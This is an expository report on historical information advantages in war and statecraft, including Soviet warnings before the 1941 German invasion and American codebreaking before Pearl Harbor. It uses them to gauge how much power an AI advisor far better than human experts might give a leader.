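# Historical cases of intelligence and information advantage in war and statecraft

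## What an information advantage is and how its effect can be judged

In war and statecraft, intelligence is information about an opponent, collected and interpreted for a decision-maker. One side has an information advantage when it knows or understands something relevant to a contest and the other side either does not know it or is unaware that its opponent does. Some of these advantages have been very large. During the Second World War, the British and Americans read much of their enemies' secret radio traffic, and Soviet agents copied the secrets of the American atomic bomb project.

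Such episodes bear on how much power a leader would gain from an AI advisor far better than any human expert. The advisor, which writers on AI also call an oracle, would only answer questions, not command troops or sign orders. No leader has had one yet. Past information advantages are probably the nearest thing to evidence, because there too one side knew far more than the other and still had to act through the people, ships and money it already had.

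The comparison needs care because an advisor can supply three different things. The first is facts about an opponent, such as where a fleet is or how much an ambassador may concede. The second is better judgment about what to do when the facts are already known, such as how large to make a convoy or whether to call a bluff. The third is new inventions. The historical record is fullest on facts, since codebreakers and spies mostly deliver those. The best evidence on judgment comes from wartime scientific advisers. On inventions, there is the case of the Soviet atomic bomb programme, which received design information from outside but still had to build the bomb.

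### From a report to an action

The military historian John Keegan lists five stages that information has to pass through before it can affect a battle (*Inteligencia militar*, 2012, the Spanish edition of *Intelligence in War*, 2003).

1. Acquisition. Someone has to get the information. What would help an adversary is usually secret, so this means agents, intercepted messages, or cameras and sensors on aircraft and satellites.
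2. Delivery. The information has to reach a person who can use it while it is still true. Keegan thinks this is usually the hardest stage, especially for a spy, whom the enemy may be watching and may arrest at the meeting place.
3. Acceptance. The recipient has to believe it. A volunteer may be an enemy plant, and one's own agent may have changed sides. An intercepted message looks more trustworthy, but it may be false too, or hold only part of the truth.
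4. Interpretation. Most intelligence arrives in scraps. Experts fit them together and disagree about which ones matter, and in the end a superior may have to guess.
5. Implementation. Intelligence officers do not command. They have to convince the generals and politicians who do, and events may meanwhile have changed what the report is worth.

Codebreaking takes up so much of this history because it can deliver intelligence quickly. Keegan, quoted in Applied Abstractions' *Military intelligence* (2007), argues that the difficulty of communicating limits even a well-placed agent, whereas the enemy's own messages give good intelligence in real time if someone can break them quickly.

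The stages come in series, so a failure at any one of them can waste a good report. If each stage went right four times in five, independently of the others, only about a third of good reports would lead to useful action. A side can also lose despite having good reports. Keegan's example, in the extract on Biblio's *Intelligence in War* page, is the Roman emperor Valens, who was in close touch with his scouts on the morning of the battle of Adrianople in 378. They had correctly reported the enemy's strength and dispositions, but Valens was defeated and killed.

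Keegan was writing about commanders in the field, and concluded that force counts for more than foreknowledge. Warner, reviewing Keegan's *Intelligence in War*, objects that it leaves out strategic intelligence for national leaders. But the five stages seem to fit a president or a negotiator just as well as a commander. The nine cases that follow run from the warnings before the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 to the prediction of Russia's attack on Ukraine in 2022, and include diplomacy and espionage as well as battles. Each can be examined to see which stages succeeded and which failed.

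### When information is worth something

Information has value only if it changes which of the available actions someone chooses. In a simple example, an attacker will land at one of two ports, each with probability one half. The defender loses 100 if that port is undefended and nothing if it is defended. With one division, the defender has to guess which port to defend and expects to lose 50. An advisor who knows the right port reduces the expected loss to 0, so the advice is worth 50. The advice is worth nothing if the defender has no divisions, because neither port can be defended, or if the defender has two, because both ports already are.

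| Divisions | Expected loss without information | Expected loss with perfect information | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the general result, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 and which Frank Ramsey had already sketched in unpublished notes in the 1920s. Free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, and it raises that value only if there is some chance that it will affect the choice. The reason is simple. Someone who waits for the report can pick the best act for each thing it might say, while someone who decides now has to pick one act to cover all of them. Write g(k, a) for the payoff of act a when the report is k, weighted by the probability of k. Then:

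Σₖ maxₐ g(k, a) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ g(k, a)

With one division in the port example, the left side is 0 and the right side is −50.

Even a report that names the right port only four times in five cuts the expected loss from 50 to 20. But the same report may be useless to a defender who starts with firmer beliefs. If the defender is already 90 per cent sure of the northern port and the report names the southern one, the northern port is still the more likely target, at about 69 per cent, so the defender leaves the division there whichever port the report names. A leader who disregards a warning that later proves correct may therefore have acted reasonably.

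The table also shows that adding force can make information less valuable. The first division raises its value from 0 to 50, but the second lowers it back to 0. *Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2022) shows that adding a single new action makes information more valuable if and only if the decision-maker becomes more sensitive to it. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (De Lara, 2026) proposes a stricter condition for every possible kind of information to be at least as valuable as before. The new problem has to amount to the old one plus a separate decision, with the two payoffs added together. A second coast with two ports and its own division would meet that condition, but a second division on the same coast does not. So a state with several separate contests should get more from a good advisor than a state with only one, provided it has something to move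 in each.

A defender needs some way to act on information to benefit from it, but this need not involve troops. Suppose the defender in the table with no division can evacuate one port without loss, which reduces the loss from a landing there from 100 to 40. Evacuating a port at random leaves an expected loss of 70, and knowing which port will be attacked reduces that to 40.

The three kinds of advice also help the defender in different ways here. With the facts, the defender knows which port to hold. With better judgment, he might notice that one division at a rail junction could reach either port in time. An invention gives him a new option, which changes the problem that the facts help to solve.

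*Communicating About Analysis* (Fischhoff, 2011) describes how intelligence analysts can use the same principle. They sketch the client's decision tree, work out which findings would most improve the choice, and deliver those first. However much they know about the enemy, they can only do this if they know what the client wants and which options the client is considering. For example, the facts a leader needs when considering sanctions depend on whether the leader worries about their effect on civilians.

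The assumptions of Good's theorem often fail in war. One is that the recipient will draw the right conclusions from the report, the stage Keegan calls interpretation. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (Xu, 2026) gives a case where seeing more makes a decision worse. A driver sees a truck in the next lane brake and takes the chance to move over, but the truck is probably braking because a car hidden behind it is cutting in. Xu puts the chance of a hidden car cutting in at 15 per cent overall and 60 per cent when the truck brakes. A driver who reacts to the truck without making that inference does worse on average than one who never looked.

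A side can also know the enemy's move and still not know enough to choose a safe response. Naumov and Yuan (2019), in *Intelligence in Strategic Games*, imagine a convoy with three possible routes. A submarine waits on one and mines block another. The British learn which route the submarine will take, so they know that one of the other two is safe, but they cannot tell which because they do not know where the mines are.

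### Protecting the source

The theorem also assumes that getting the information does not change the situation. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure it is dry, using it up.

Secret intelligence has a similar weakness, mostly when it is used. If a navy sinks every ship whose route it finds in decrypted messages, the enemy may work out why and change the cipher. Source protection means limiting the use of intelligence so that the opponent does not discover the source and close it. This means missing some opportunities, and it often causes delay. Hinsley (1992) mentions in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* that in July 1942 the British let staff in Cairo decrypt one especially valuable German key there to save time. He calls this a rare exception to the wartime rules for Ultra,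 the Allied name for intelligence from the enemy's high-grade ciphers.

Sandomirskiy (2015), in *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values*, traces the mathematical theory of this trade-off to reports that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler wrote in the early 1960s for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which wanted a way to think about repeated negotiations with the Soviet Union. In the theory, two players play the same game many times, and only one of them knows which game it is. Each time the informed player uses the secret, the other can learn something from the move. If the game would be even without the secret, and each player has finitely many moves, the total gain from the secret over N rounds grows no faster than the square root of N. A hundred rounds therefore bring at most something like ten times the gain of one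 round.

In some games the total gain stops growing. Sandomirskiy's example is a trader who knows what an asset is worth. If prices can move by any amount, the trader can reveal the secret a little at a time and keep profiting, but if there is a smallest price step, every profitable bid reveals much of the secret and the total gain is limited. By analogy, a source that is useful only for conspicuous actions should lose its value sooner than one that supports many small adjustments.

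*Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-sum Games* (2021) considers an informed player who faces two uninformed ones, such as a military power negotiating with two countries. Each uninformed player can learn from how the informed player treats the other, and the informed player can never get more in total than it would from two separate contests.

Real intelligence services may do better than these models suggest, because their victims may suspect nothing, whereas the uninformed player in the models knows that the other side holds a secret and watches for it. According to Naumov and Yuan, the British and German navies took turns reading each other's messages from 1941 to 1943, and neither realised that its own code was insecure. A navy could notice this only when both sides were reading each other's messages at the same time, because it could then see from the enemy's messages that the enemy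 knew too much. This happened in May 1943, and the Allies promptly changed their convoy cipher. The Germans never broke the new one.

### Judging the effect

Finding out what a leader knew is a different task from finding out what difference it made. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and later edited the official history of British wartime intelligence, made this distinction about Ultra, the intelligence from decrypted enemy messages. The archives show what Ultra reported, when each report arrived, what other intelligence the recipients had, and what orders followed. They cannot show how Ultra affected the course of the war, because its effect is already part of the war as it happened. To measure that effect, a historian has to estimate how the war would have gone without Ultra. Such an estimate is a counterfactual, a reasoned account of what would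 have happened if one thing had been different.

In this report, a factor is decisive if the outcome would probably have been different without it, not if it only brought about the same outcome faster or with fewer losses. Judging whether intelligence was decisive therefore requires asking what other information the side would have had. Before and during the battles of Medenine and Mareth in Tunisia in March 1943, Ultra gave good notice of German plans and full details of German strength. But Hinsley does not count it as decisive there, because commanders were already learning enough from field intelligence and air reconnaissance.

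Hinsley called counterfactual history a difficult, "not to say a dubious" exercise, and his rule for limiting the risk was to depart as little as possible from the reconstructed record. In practice, this favours arguments with few causal steps, because each step gives the people involved another chance to compensate for the intelligence the historian has removed. Historians can judge fairly well whether a convoy would have sailed into a line of submarines without a particular decrypt. Hinsley's argument that Ultra shortened the war needs many more steps, and he stopped it himself when it reached the eastern front and the atomic bomb.

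The historical record is biased in several ways, first by secrecy. Ultra stayed secret until the 1970s. The standard histories and memoirs written before then attribute its effects to other causes, because their writers either did not know of it or could not mention it. A general who had read his opponent's orders could appear remarkably intuitive in his own memoirs. When the secret came out, some writers exaggerated Ultra's importance, and Hinsley had to deny that it had been of any use in the Battle of Britain.

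Memoirs and popular books also exaggerate the role of spies. Hastings (1984), in *Bletchley's victory*, complained of a huge market for books that gave decisive roles to peripheral figures such as Sir William Stephenson. When people with first-hand knowledge objected, authors and publishers attributed the objections to the official security machine. Keegan partly blames spy fiction, which dwells on technique and seldom shows what the spy's work achieved.

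Hindsight especially distorts how people judge warnings. After an attack, it is easy to find the report that named the right day and forget those that named other days. A defender who was 90 per cent sure that the enemy would land at a northern port looks foolish once it lands in the south.

Dramatic cases can also distort judgments of how much intelligence usually matters. An article on the CIA's website argues that intelligence can be decisive, citing five battles: First Bull Run, Tannenberg, Midway, Inchon and the Israeli air strike that opened the Six-Day War. Five chosen battles can show that this sometimes happens but not how often, because nobody has counted the battles in which a commander had equally good intelligence and it made no difference. The nine cases from 1941 to 2022 are famous too, so they are better evidence of how much an information advantage can do than of how much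 it usually does.

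## Soviet warnings before the German invasion of June 1941

On 22 June 1941 about three million German soldiers attacked the Soviet Union on a front of nearly 2,000 miles. The two countries had signed a non-aggression pact in August 1939 and then divided Poland between them. A Soviet train carrying supplies for Germany crossed the border only hours before the attack. The surprise was almost complete, and within days the Germans had destroyed most of the Soviet aircraft and mechanised forces near the border. Yet warnings had been reaching Moscow for almost nine months. In Keegan's terms, they were acquired and delivered but not accepted.

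### What reached Moscow

The Red Army had its own intelligence service, the GRU. The state security service, called the NKGB from February 1941, ran a separate network of agents abroad.

The best reports came from Berlin. On 29 September 1940 a source code-named Ariets reported that Hitler intended to "resolve problems in the east" the following spring, according to the Washington Examiner's *Stalin's Blindness*. The NKGB had two agents inside the German government, Korsikanets in the economics ministry and Starshina at air force headquarters. In April 1941 both reported that Germany had firmly decided to attack, according to Hill's (2010) *Offense, Defence or the Worst of Both Worlds?*. They described the preparations in detail but gave no definite date.

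Another message came from Berlin on 16 June. Pavel Fitin, the head of NKGB foreign intelligence, recalled in memoirs written in 1970 that it named 22 June as the day of the invasion. Stalin called him in the next afternoon and asked what kind of man the source was. Fitin answered that he was a well-informed German in the Air Ministry who wanted to help fight fascism. According to Fitin (2015), in *Soviet Intelligence in World War II*, Stalin replied, "Disinformation! You are free to go." Fitin may have remembered the warning as more exact than it was, since a list of predicted dates on the site Weapons and Warfare gives "June 22–25" for a report of 16 June.

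Richard Sorge, a Soviet agent in Tokyo working under cover as a German journalist, is much more famous than Starshina, but Hill finds his reports from that spring less useful. Sorge depended on what the German ambassador and military attaché told him, and before May he could supply neither a date nor evidence that Germany was committed to attacking. On 21 June his radio operator sent another message, saying that the ambassador now thought war inevitable, but Sorge still had no date.

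Warnings also came from other capitals. The Soviet military mission in Bucharest reported on 26 March that Germany would attack in two or three months. On 17 April an officer in Prague correctly reported that the attack would come in the second half of June. A telegram sent from Sofia on 20 June, listed in the Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)*, gave 21 or 22 June as possible dates.

Evidence from the border was harder to dismiss as gossip. By 5 May the GRU had counted 103 to 107 German divisions facing the Soviet Union. German reconnaissance aircraft kept flying over Soviet territory, and captured saboteurs had orders to report to any German unit they met on the Soviet side if the invasion began before they returned. In the last days before the invasion, the Germans were taking down their own barbed wire.

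Gateway to Russia's *Did Stalin know Germany was going to attack the USSR?* recounts that Winston Churchill's first message to Stalin, in June 1940, warned only of Germany's growing power over Europe. Britain had no evidence of a planned invasion then, but by April 1941 decrypted German messages showed armoured divisions moving between Romania and southern Poland. Churchill sent this news to Stafford Cripps, his ambassador in Moscow, on 3 April, and it took just over a fortnight to reach Stalin. The Americans also warned Moscow. Histclo's *Allied Ultra and Magic Warnings to Stalin on Barbarossa* links their knowledge to Sam Woods, of the American embassy in Berlin.

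The British gave Ivan Maisky, the Soviet ambassador in London, figures on German troop concentrations without telling him that they came from codebreaking. On 21 June he still reported that he thought an attack unlikely. Hiding the source probably made a good warning look like just another British opinion.

Writers often put the number of warnings at 87. Steury (2006), in *What Stalin Knew*, a review for the CIA's journal, cites this as "one count" of separate, credible warnings in 1940 and 1941. According to Defense Media Network, it includes reports from spies, messages from Churchill and Roosevelt, and the word of a German deserter on the eve of the attack. The count therefore mixes very different kinds of evidence, and some of the warnings may have had the same origin. According to Jesse Greenspan, Soviet intelligence purportedly named the exact or almost exact date 47 times in the ten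 days before the invasion.

Steury warns against treating every suggestive item as a warning. Neither the German troop movements in July 1940 nor Hitler's visit to two battleships on the Baltic coast in May 1941 necessarily had anything to do with an invasion. A count of warnings also leaves out the reports that suggested Germany would not invade.

### Why the warnings failed

The warnings gave conflicting dates for the invasion. Weapons and Warfare counts at least fourteen specific predictions whose dates had passed by 21 June, including March, 6 April, 20 April, 18 May, 25 May and 15 June. Some may have been true when the agents sent them, because in late March Hitler postponed the invasion to attack Yugoslavia first. From Moscow, a postponed attack looked the same as a false alarm. The historian Kirill Anderson writes in *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion* that the Soviet agencies contradicted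 one another and that Stalin preferred the reports that put the war later.

Germany could not hide three million men, so it gave false explanations for their presence. The historian Stephen Kotkin described two of these in an interview with the Hoover Institution (2018). One was that the troops were going to attack British positions in the Middle East. The other was that they were there for blackmail, and that Hitler would invade only if Stalin refused to hand over Ukraine or something like it. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, had his staff spread a rumour that Hitler wanted a 99-year lease on Ukraine. Many British officials also expected an ultimatum, and some still did after reading decrypted German war orders.

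The blackmail story was effective because Germany would have massed its troops in the same way for blackmail as for a real invasion. If Stalin had thought blackmail four times as likely as attack, the odds would have stayed at four to one no matter how many divisions his agents counted. To change them, he needed evidence that fitted one explanation better than the other. Starshina's report of a firm decision to attack was evidence of this kind. Hitler's silence also became stronger evidence of an attack as time passed, since a blackmailer eventually has to make a demand, but Stalin kept waiting for one.

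The Germans also mixed obvious falsehoods into the reports Soviet agents were picking up. Kotkin thinks Stalin recognised some of these and then distrusted everything that came with them. Stalin had little firmer evidence to check the reports against, because most of the intelligence on his desk on 21 June was hearsay, not stolen documents, and the Soviet codebreaking service was weak. Jonathan Haslam, a historian of Soviet intelligence quoted by the University of Cambridge, describes the damage that repression and backward technology had done to the service as "shocking".

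Stalin's own reasoning reinforced the deception. He inferred that Hitler would not attack until he had dealt with Britain, because Germany had lost the First World War fighting on two fronts, Britain was still undefeated, and an invasion would put at risk the Soviet grain and oil that Germany needed. These premises were true, but Hitler thought that defeating the Soviet Union would leave Britain isolated. He also expected to win quickly in the east, so a second front worried him much less than Stalin assumed.

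Britain had an obvious conflict of interest in warning the Soviet Union, because it was fighting Germany almost alone and would gain enormously if the Soviets joined the war. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, was still asking decades later how anyone could have trusted Churchill on this. The suspicion had some basis. According to the historian Gabriel Gorodetsky, whose book *Grand Delusion* Anderson (2000) reviewed, after Hitler's deputy Rudolf Hess flew to Scotland in May 1941, the British tried to increase Soviet fears that they might make peace with Germany. This may have made things worse. On 2 June Lavrentiy Beria, head of the security police, gave Stalin a very detailed account of the German deployments, then concluded that if Germany did attack, it would probably be because it had reached an agreement with Britain.

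Finally, Stalin feared that preparing for war would start one. He thought a full mobilisation might give Hitler a reason to attack, or give one to German generals who wanted war more than Hitler did. Acting on a false report could therefore do more harm than in the example of the two ports, where the defender only guards the wrong port, so Stalin needed much stronger evidence before he would act. On 5 April border troops received orders that, in any clash, no bullets should land on German territory. Soviet aircraft had to stay six miles from the border. On 20 June the port of Riga reported that all 25 German ships there were about to leave, some without finishing loading. Stalin let them go because detaining them might have looked like an act of war.

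The next evening another German soldier crossed the border and said the attack would begin within hours. Stalin asked whether German generals had sent him as a provocation. Semyon Timoshenko, the defence commissar, and Georgy Zhukov, the chief of staff, pressed for action. Stalin allowed the border troops to raise their readiness, but they remained under strict orders not to provoke the Germans.

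### Proskurov and Golikov

Ivan Proskurov, an air force officer, headed the GRU in 1939 and 1940 and insisted on giving Stalin unwelcome news. Stalin dismissed him in July 1940, and the regime shot him in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin's views. He remained in favor under Stalin and later became a marshal.

Officers could easily see that it was safer not to contradict Stalin, but the cases are not entirely clear-cut. The regime shot other senior officers together with Proskurov, so his reports may not have been the only reason for his death. Fitin defended his Berlin source to Stalin in person, yet he kept his job throughout the war and fell into disgrace only afterwards. Golikov advised on 20 March that the rumours of war that spring be treated as British or German disinformation, but he did not hide everything. On 5 May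 he reported that the German buildup was continuing. He also passed on the Prague report, which Stalin returned with a note in red ink: "English provocation! Investigate!"

Golikov's figures may have done more harm than his omissions. He reported about 120 German divisions facing the Soviet Union and slightly more facing Britain, which fit the theory that Hitler was still busy in the west. Weapons and Warfare puts the actual force in the east at about 200 divisions, 154 of them German.

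The men who could have challenged such estimates were afraid. Zhukov recalled that anyone who told Stalin plainly that he was wrong might be taken straight to "have coffee with Beria". But Zhukov and Timoshenko also assumed that Stalin had better information than they did. When Vladimir Dekanozov, the ambassador in Berlin, finally reported that an invasion was imminent, Stalin decided that British agents had fooled him.

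### Three explanations of Stalin's conduct

David Murphy, a retired CIA officer, went through the published Soviet documents for his book *What Stalin Knew* (2005) and concluded that the intelligence was good and Stalin refused to believe it. Steury agrees that the responsibility was Stalin's alone.

Murphy gives great weight to two letters from Hitler to Stalin, which he found in Russian publications and printed in English. Hitler says in them that the troops are in the east to escape British bombing and to conceal preparations for invading Britain. He gives his word of honour as head of state that Germany will not attack. If the letters are genuine, Stalin had a personal assurance to weigh against his spies' reports. Steury finds the letters hard to dismiss but expects some to question them. HistoryNet's *What Stalin Knew* is more sceptical of them, since they supposedly belong to a longer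 correspondence that has not survived. Murphy's case does not really need them, because there is plenty of other evidence of German deception.

Gorodetsky sees a more rational Stalin. He argues that the reports were ambiguous and that Stalin was trying to buy time to rebuild the army, with the troops on the border as a show of force. He blames Stalin for deceiving himself but doubts that Stalin had any safe alternative. Truman Anderson objects that Stalin had more freedom than this implies. For instance, one obstacle to better relations with Britain was the Soviet demand that it recognise the annexation of the Baltic states. In *Stalin and the German invasion of Russia 1941*, Haslam (2000) asks how a level-headed ruler could have killed so many of his officers and intelligence staff while Hitler was preparing for war. After those purges, Moscow had no contact with its agents in London throughout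 1940.

Murphy and Gorodetsky may each be right about a different period. Czak (2014), in *Soviet Intelligence on the Eve of War, 1939-1941*, finds that the intelligence as a whole was muddled and easy to discount until about the beginning of June, when it became clear that Germany was about to invade. Stalin's doubts in April therefore look much more reasonable than his certainty on 17 June.

The former Soviet officer who writes as Viktor Suvorov claims that Stalin was about to attack Germany and that Hitler only struck first. He points to the Soviet forces massed near the border and the Red Army's offensive doctrine. Some evidence from May 1941 also supports his claim. Stalin told graduating officers on 5 May that it was time to move from defence to offence, and a plan by Zhukov and Timoshenko dated 15 May proposed attacking the German army before it was ready.

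The existence of a plan to attack Germany does not show that Stalin had decided to carry it out. Zhukov reportedly said after the war that Stalin had sharply rejected the idea, and Gorodetsky's archival research supports him. The army was also in no state to attack. Its mobilisation plan assigned 6.5 million men to the west, but fewer than half of them were there by 22 June. Many mechanised units were badly short of equipment, and the second line of troops was too far back to exploit any success by the first. Stalin's efforts to avoid even small incidents would make little sense just before an offensive. The Germans were not reacting to a Soviet threat either. Franz Halder, chief of the German general staff, justified the invasion by saying that "we cannot expect them to do us the favor of attacking".

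### What earlier belief could have changed

Stalin had about 2.7 million men, 10,400 tanks and 9,500 aircraft in the west, facing some 3.5 million German and allied troops with 3,600 tanks and 2,700 aircraft. But most of the Soviet tanks and aircraft were out of date, and only about half of the army's officers had completed a military school. The troops were too far forward to defend in depth, and they were not in their firing positions.

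If Stalin had believed Fitin on 17 June, he would have had five days to prepare, enough to disperse aircraft, issue ammunition and man the anti-tank defences, but not to redeploy an army. Czak thinks that by June it was probably too late to respond without the Germans noticing. But this mattered less than Stalin feared, because Hitler had already decided to attack.

Had Stalin believed the warnings in the winter or early spring, they could have helped more. Hill argues that a defensive deployment, with even part of the army properly ready, would probably have allowed many more Soviet soldiers to help wear the Germans down. He also understands why Stalin would have resisted it, because a defensive strategy was hard to justify after years of boasting about Soviet strength. Attacking the Germans in May 1941 would have been riskier. A year later, when the Red Army had fewer supply problems, its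 attempt to forestall a German offensive near Kharkov arguably helped the Germans.

Molotov argued in his defence that acting on the warnings would only have made Hitler attack sooner. This assumes that Hitler was waiting for an excuse and could have attacked earlier, but in May Hitler was still assembling his army after the Balkan campaign.

The Soviet Union won the war, but about 27 million Soviet people died in it. By the definition used here, Stalin's disbelief was therefore not decisive for the war as a whole, though it probably was for the scale of the disaster on the border.

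### What Germany did not know

Hitler had much worse information about Soviet strength than Stalin had about German intentions. In 1942 he told Marshal Mannerheim, the Finnish military leader, that if anyone had told him a country could start with 35,000 tanks, he would have called them crazy. He claimed Germany had already destroyed more than 34,000. Weapons and Warfare gives the Soviet total in 1941 as 25,000, still several times the German total.

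Stalin hoped to deter a German attack by letting the Germans see Soviet military strength. He arranged for Germans to visit his tank and aircraft factories and left their reconnaissance planes almost undisturbed, but the Germans used the flights to prepare their invasion.

Hitler told Mannerheim that he would have invaded even if he had known how many tanks the Soviets had, though the decision would have been harder. If so, an accurate count would not have changed his decision to invade. It might still have helped Germany plan the campaign, because an army that expected a long war would have needed more reserves and winter equipment.

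### Sorge's report on Japan

In September 1941 Sorge reported from Tokyo that Japan would not attack the Soviet Union that year. In the popular version of the story, this let Stalin bring divisions from Siberia and the Far East to save Moscow. Stalin had troops who could defend either end of the country, so a report that the east was safe could be valuable.

The effect of Sorge's report on Japan is disputed. Stalin had begun moving units west from the Far East and the Trans-Baikal region in late April and early May, as Hill records, long before Sorge could rule out a Japanese attack. Sorge was probably not Moscow's only source on Japan, and with the Germans approaching the capital, Stalin might well have risked moving troops from the east without his report. The report probably made the later transfers easier to order, and perhaps larger, but this does not show that it saved Moscow.

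## American codebreaking before Pearl Harbor

On the morning of 7 December 1941, aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked the American Pacific Fleet at its base in Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, and killed more than 2,400 people. Unlike Stalin, who had rejected good reports that Germany would attack him, American leaders believed that Japan was about to go to war. Their codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, often about as soon as the Japanese diplomats did. But they could not read the Japanese navy's main code and did not know where its carriers were going.

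### Diplomatic and naval codes

The Japanese foreign ministry enciphered its most secret messages on a machine that the Americans called Purple. It came into use in February 1939, and a US Army team under William Friedman took 18 months to reconstruct it. Intelligence from these and other decrypted diplomatic messages was called Magic, and only a few people received it. *Pearl Harbor Revisited* (Parker, 2013), published by the National Security Agency, lists the recipients as the White House, the secretaries of state, war and the navy, the service chiefs General George Marshall and Admiral Harold Stark, and a handful of their senior officers.

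Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet from Hawaii, was not on the distribution list for Magic. His staff could not decode diplomatic messages. Washington also wanted to protect the source and keep the evaluation of diplomatic material for itself, so after July 1941 it sent him nothing directly from Magic.

The Japanese navy used a different system, later known as JN-25. A clerk looked up each word in a codebook of about 30,000 five-digit numbers, then took a second five-digit number from another book and added it to the first digit by digit, without carrying. In an example from Wilford (2002), *Decoding Pearl Harbor*, the carrier Kaga is 01905 and the second number is 00989, so the clerk transmits 01884. A codebreaker has to find and subtract the second number, then work out that 01905 means Kaga.

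By late 1941 the Americans could do the subtraction but knew what only a few of the code numbers meant. Hanyok (2008), in *Catching the Fox Unaware*, says they had recovered the meanings of about 4,000 numbers, roughly a tenth of the codebook. Most were digits and stock phrases from routine reports. This did not let them read a tenth of the messages. Hanyok compares their task to reading a foreign text with a dictionary that defines a random tenth of the words.

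Historians still disagree about whether American codebreakers could read anything useful in JN-25 before Pearl Harbor. Wilford found a letter of 16 November 1941 from John Lietwiler, an officer at the codebreaking station on Corregidor in the Philippines, who wrote that his unit was reading enough current traffic "to keep two translators very busy". But *Breaking of JN 25* (Oleson, 2021) quotes the historian Stephen Budiansky, who concluded from the Navy's monthly reports that it had not read a single JN-25 message from the previous twelve months. Parker's account may explain most of the difference. He says Corregidor read a few current messages, but these were always reports of ships arriving and departing. Lietwiler's letter is good evidence that the codebreakers were making progress, but it does not show that anyone had read a Japanese plan.

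Since they could not read the messages, the Americans relied on traffic analysis, drawing conclusions from who transmitted, when, where and how much. Commander Joseph Rochefort's unit in Hawaii did this well. From July onwards it described Japanese forces gathering for a move south, which came in December. But commanders distrusted conclusions that no readable message supported, and Parker writes that they treated such conclusions as something like an elaborate rumour.

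### The signals of autumn 1941

On 24 September the Japanese foreign ministry asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide the waters of Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships lay in each. Army translators in Washington finished translating the message on 9 October. Intelligence officers there saw it, but nobody sent it to Kimmel or to General Walter Short, the Army commander in Hawaii. The officers could easily have read it as ordinary spying, because Tokyo was also asking about ships and aircraft in Panama, Manila and the ports of the American west coast.

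On 2 December, Tokyo also asked its Honolulu consulate whether the warships had torpedo nets. The consulate answered on 6 December that it thought the battleships had none. The Army translated the answer on 8 December and the question on 30 December.

Magic showed much more clearly that war was close. On 22 November Tokyo told its ambassador in Washington that without an agreement by the 29th, "things are automatically going to happen". In the first days of December it ordered embassies to burn their codes. Kimmel did not see the diplomatic messages, but Stark sent him warnings that were probably based on them. On 24 November Stark warned of a possible Japanese move in any direction, including against the Philippines or Guam. On 27 November he sent what he called a war warning, which said that an attack was expected within days and listed the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra peninsula in Malaya,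 and Borneo as possible targets. Neither message mentioned Hawaii. Short received a separate Army warning and prepared mainly against sabotage.

The last diplomatic message was Japan's reply to the American proposals of 26 November, sent in fourteen parts. Roosevelt read the first thirteen on the evening of 6 December. The fourteenth, which broke off the negotiations, reached him the next morning. Tokyo also ordered the reply delivered at 1 p.m. in Washington, which was 7.30 a.m. in Hawaii. The messages did not mention Pearl Harbor, and the delivery time was their only clue to the target. Marshall sent the Pacific commands another warning, but Short received it only after the attack.

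Kimmel knew that the Japanese carriers had gone quiet. In early December Rochefort's unit told him it could not locate four of them, according to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*. Naval intelligence in Washington had the same evidence but judged that they were in Japanese home waters.

Hanyok argues that the Japanese had worked hard to produce this mistake. They combined radio silence with false transmissions, and American direction finders in the Philippines kept placing the carriers' call signs in an arc that covered Japan. The Japanese had learned to be careful that July, when a British station in Hong Kong located a carrier that had sent urgent messages near Formosa. A Japanese radio team on board the carrier Soryu intercepted the British report, which revealed what British direction finders could do.

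The false picture was also believable because the Japanese fleet had for decades practised waiting near home for the Americans to come to it. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the fleet's commander, reversed this plan in January 1941, and in April the navy put its carriers under a single command, the First Air Fleet. Rochefort's unit noticed that name in radio traffic on 3 November but could not tell what it meant.

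### Wohlstetter on signals and noise

The best-known explanation of the surprise comes from *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) by Roberta Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation. She distinguished signals, which are pieces of evidence that point to a particular danger, from noise, the irrelevant or contradictory material that arrives with them. She wrote that the attack was "presaged by a mass and variety of signals" yet achieved complete surprise. The message about the five harbour areas was easy to pick out after the attack, but in October it was one of many Japanese espionage requests, and nobody yet knew which of them would matter. Some later writers conclude that failures of this kind are inevitable.

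Much of the intelligence that drew American attention away from Pearl Harbor in 1941 was accurate. Japan was about to attack the Philippines and Malaya, and the better the Americans followed those preparations, the less reason they had to look elsewhere.

In January 1941 Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, passed on a story from the Peruvian minister that Japan would begin a war with a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor. The warning was correct but hard to recognise as such, because it was a diplomat's rumour and Washington had no agents in Japan who could check it.

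In March 1941 two commanders in Hawaii, General Frederick Martin and Admiral Patrick Bellinger, wrote that a fast Japanese raiding force might arrive with no warning from intelligence. The Americans had therefore imagined an attack like the one on Pearl Harbor, but in November they did not think it likely enough to act on. The congressional committee that investigated the attack concluded in 1946 that greater imagination would have helped, which seems only partly right.

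### Parker's unread naval messages

Unlike Wohlstetter, who wrote about the evidence people had, Parker studied evidence that the US Navy had intercepted but could not read. Between early September and 4 December 1941, the Navy's stations in Hawaii, Guam and the Philippines recorded 26,581 Japanese naval messages. Navy codebreakers decrypted and translated some of them only between September 1945 and May 1946.

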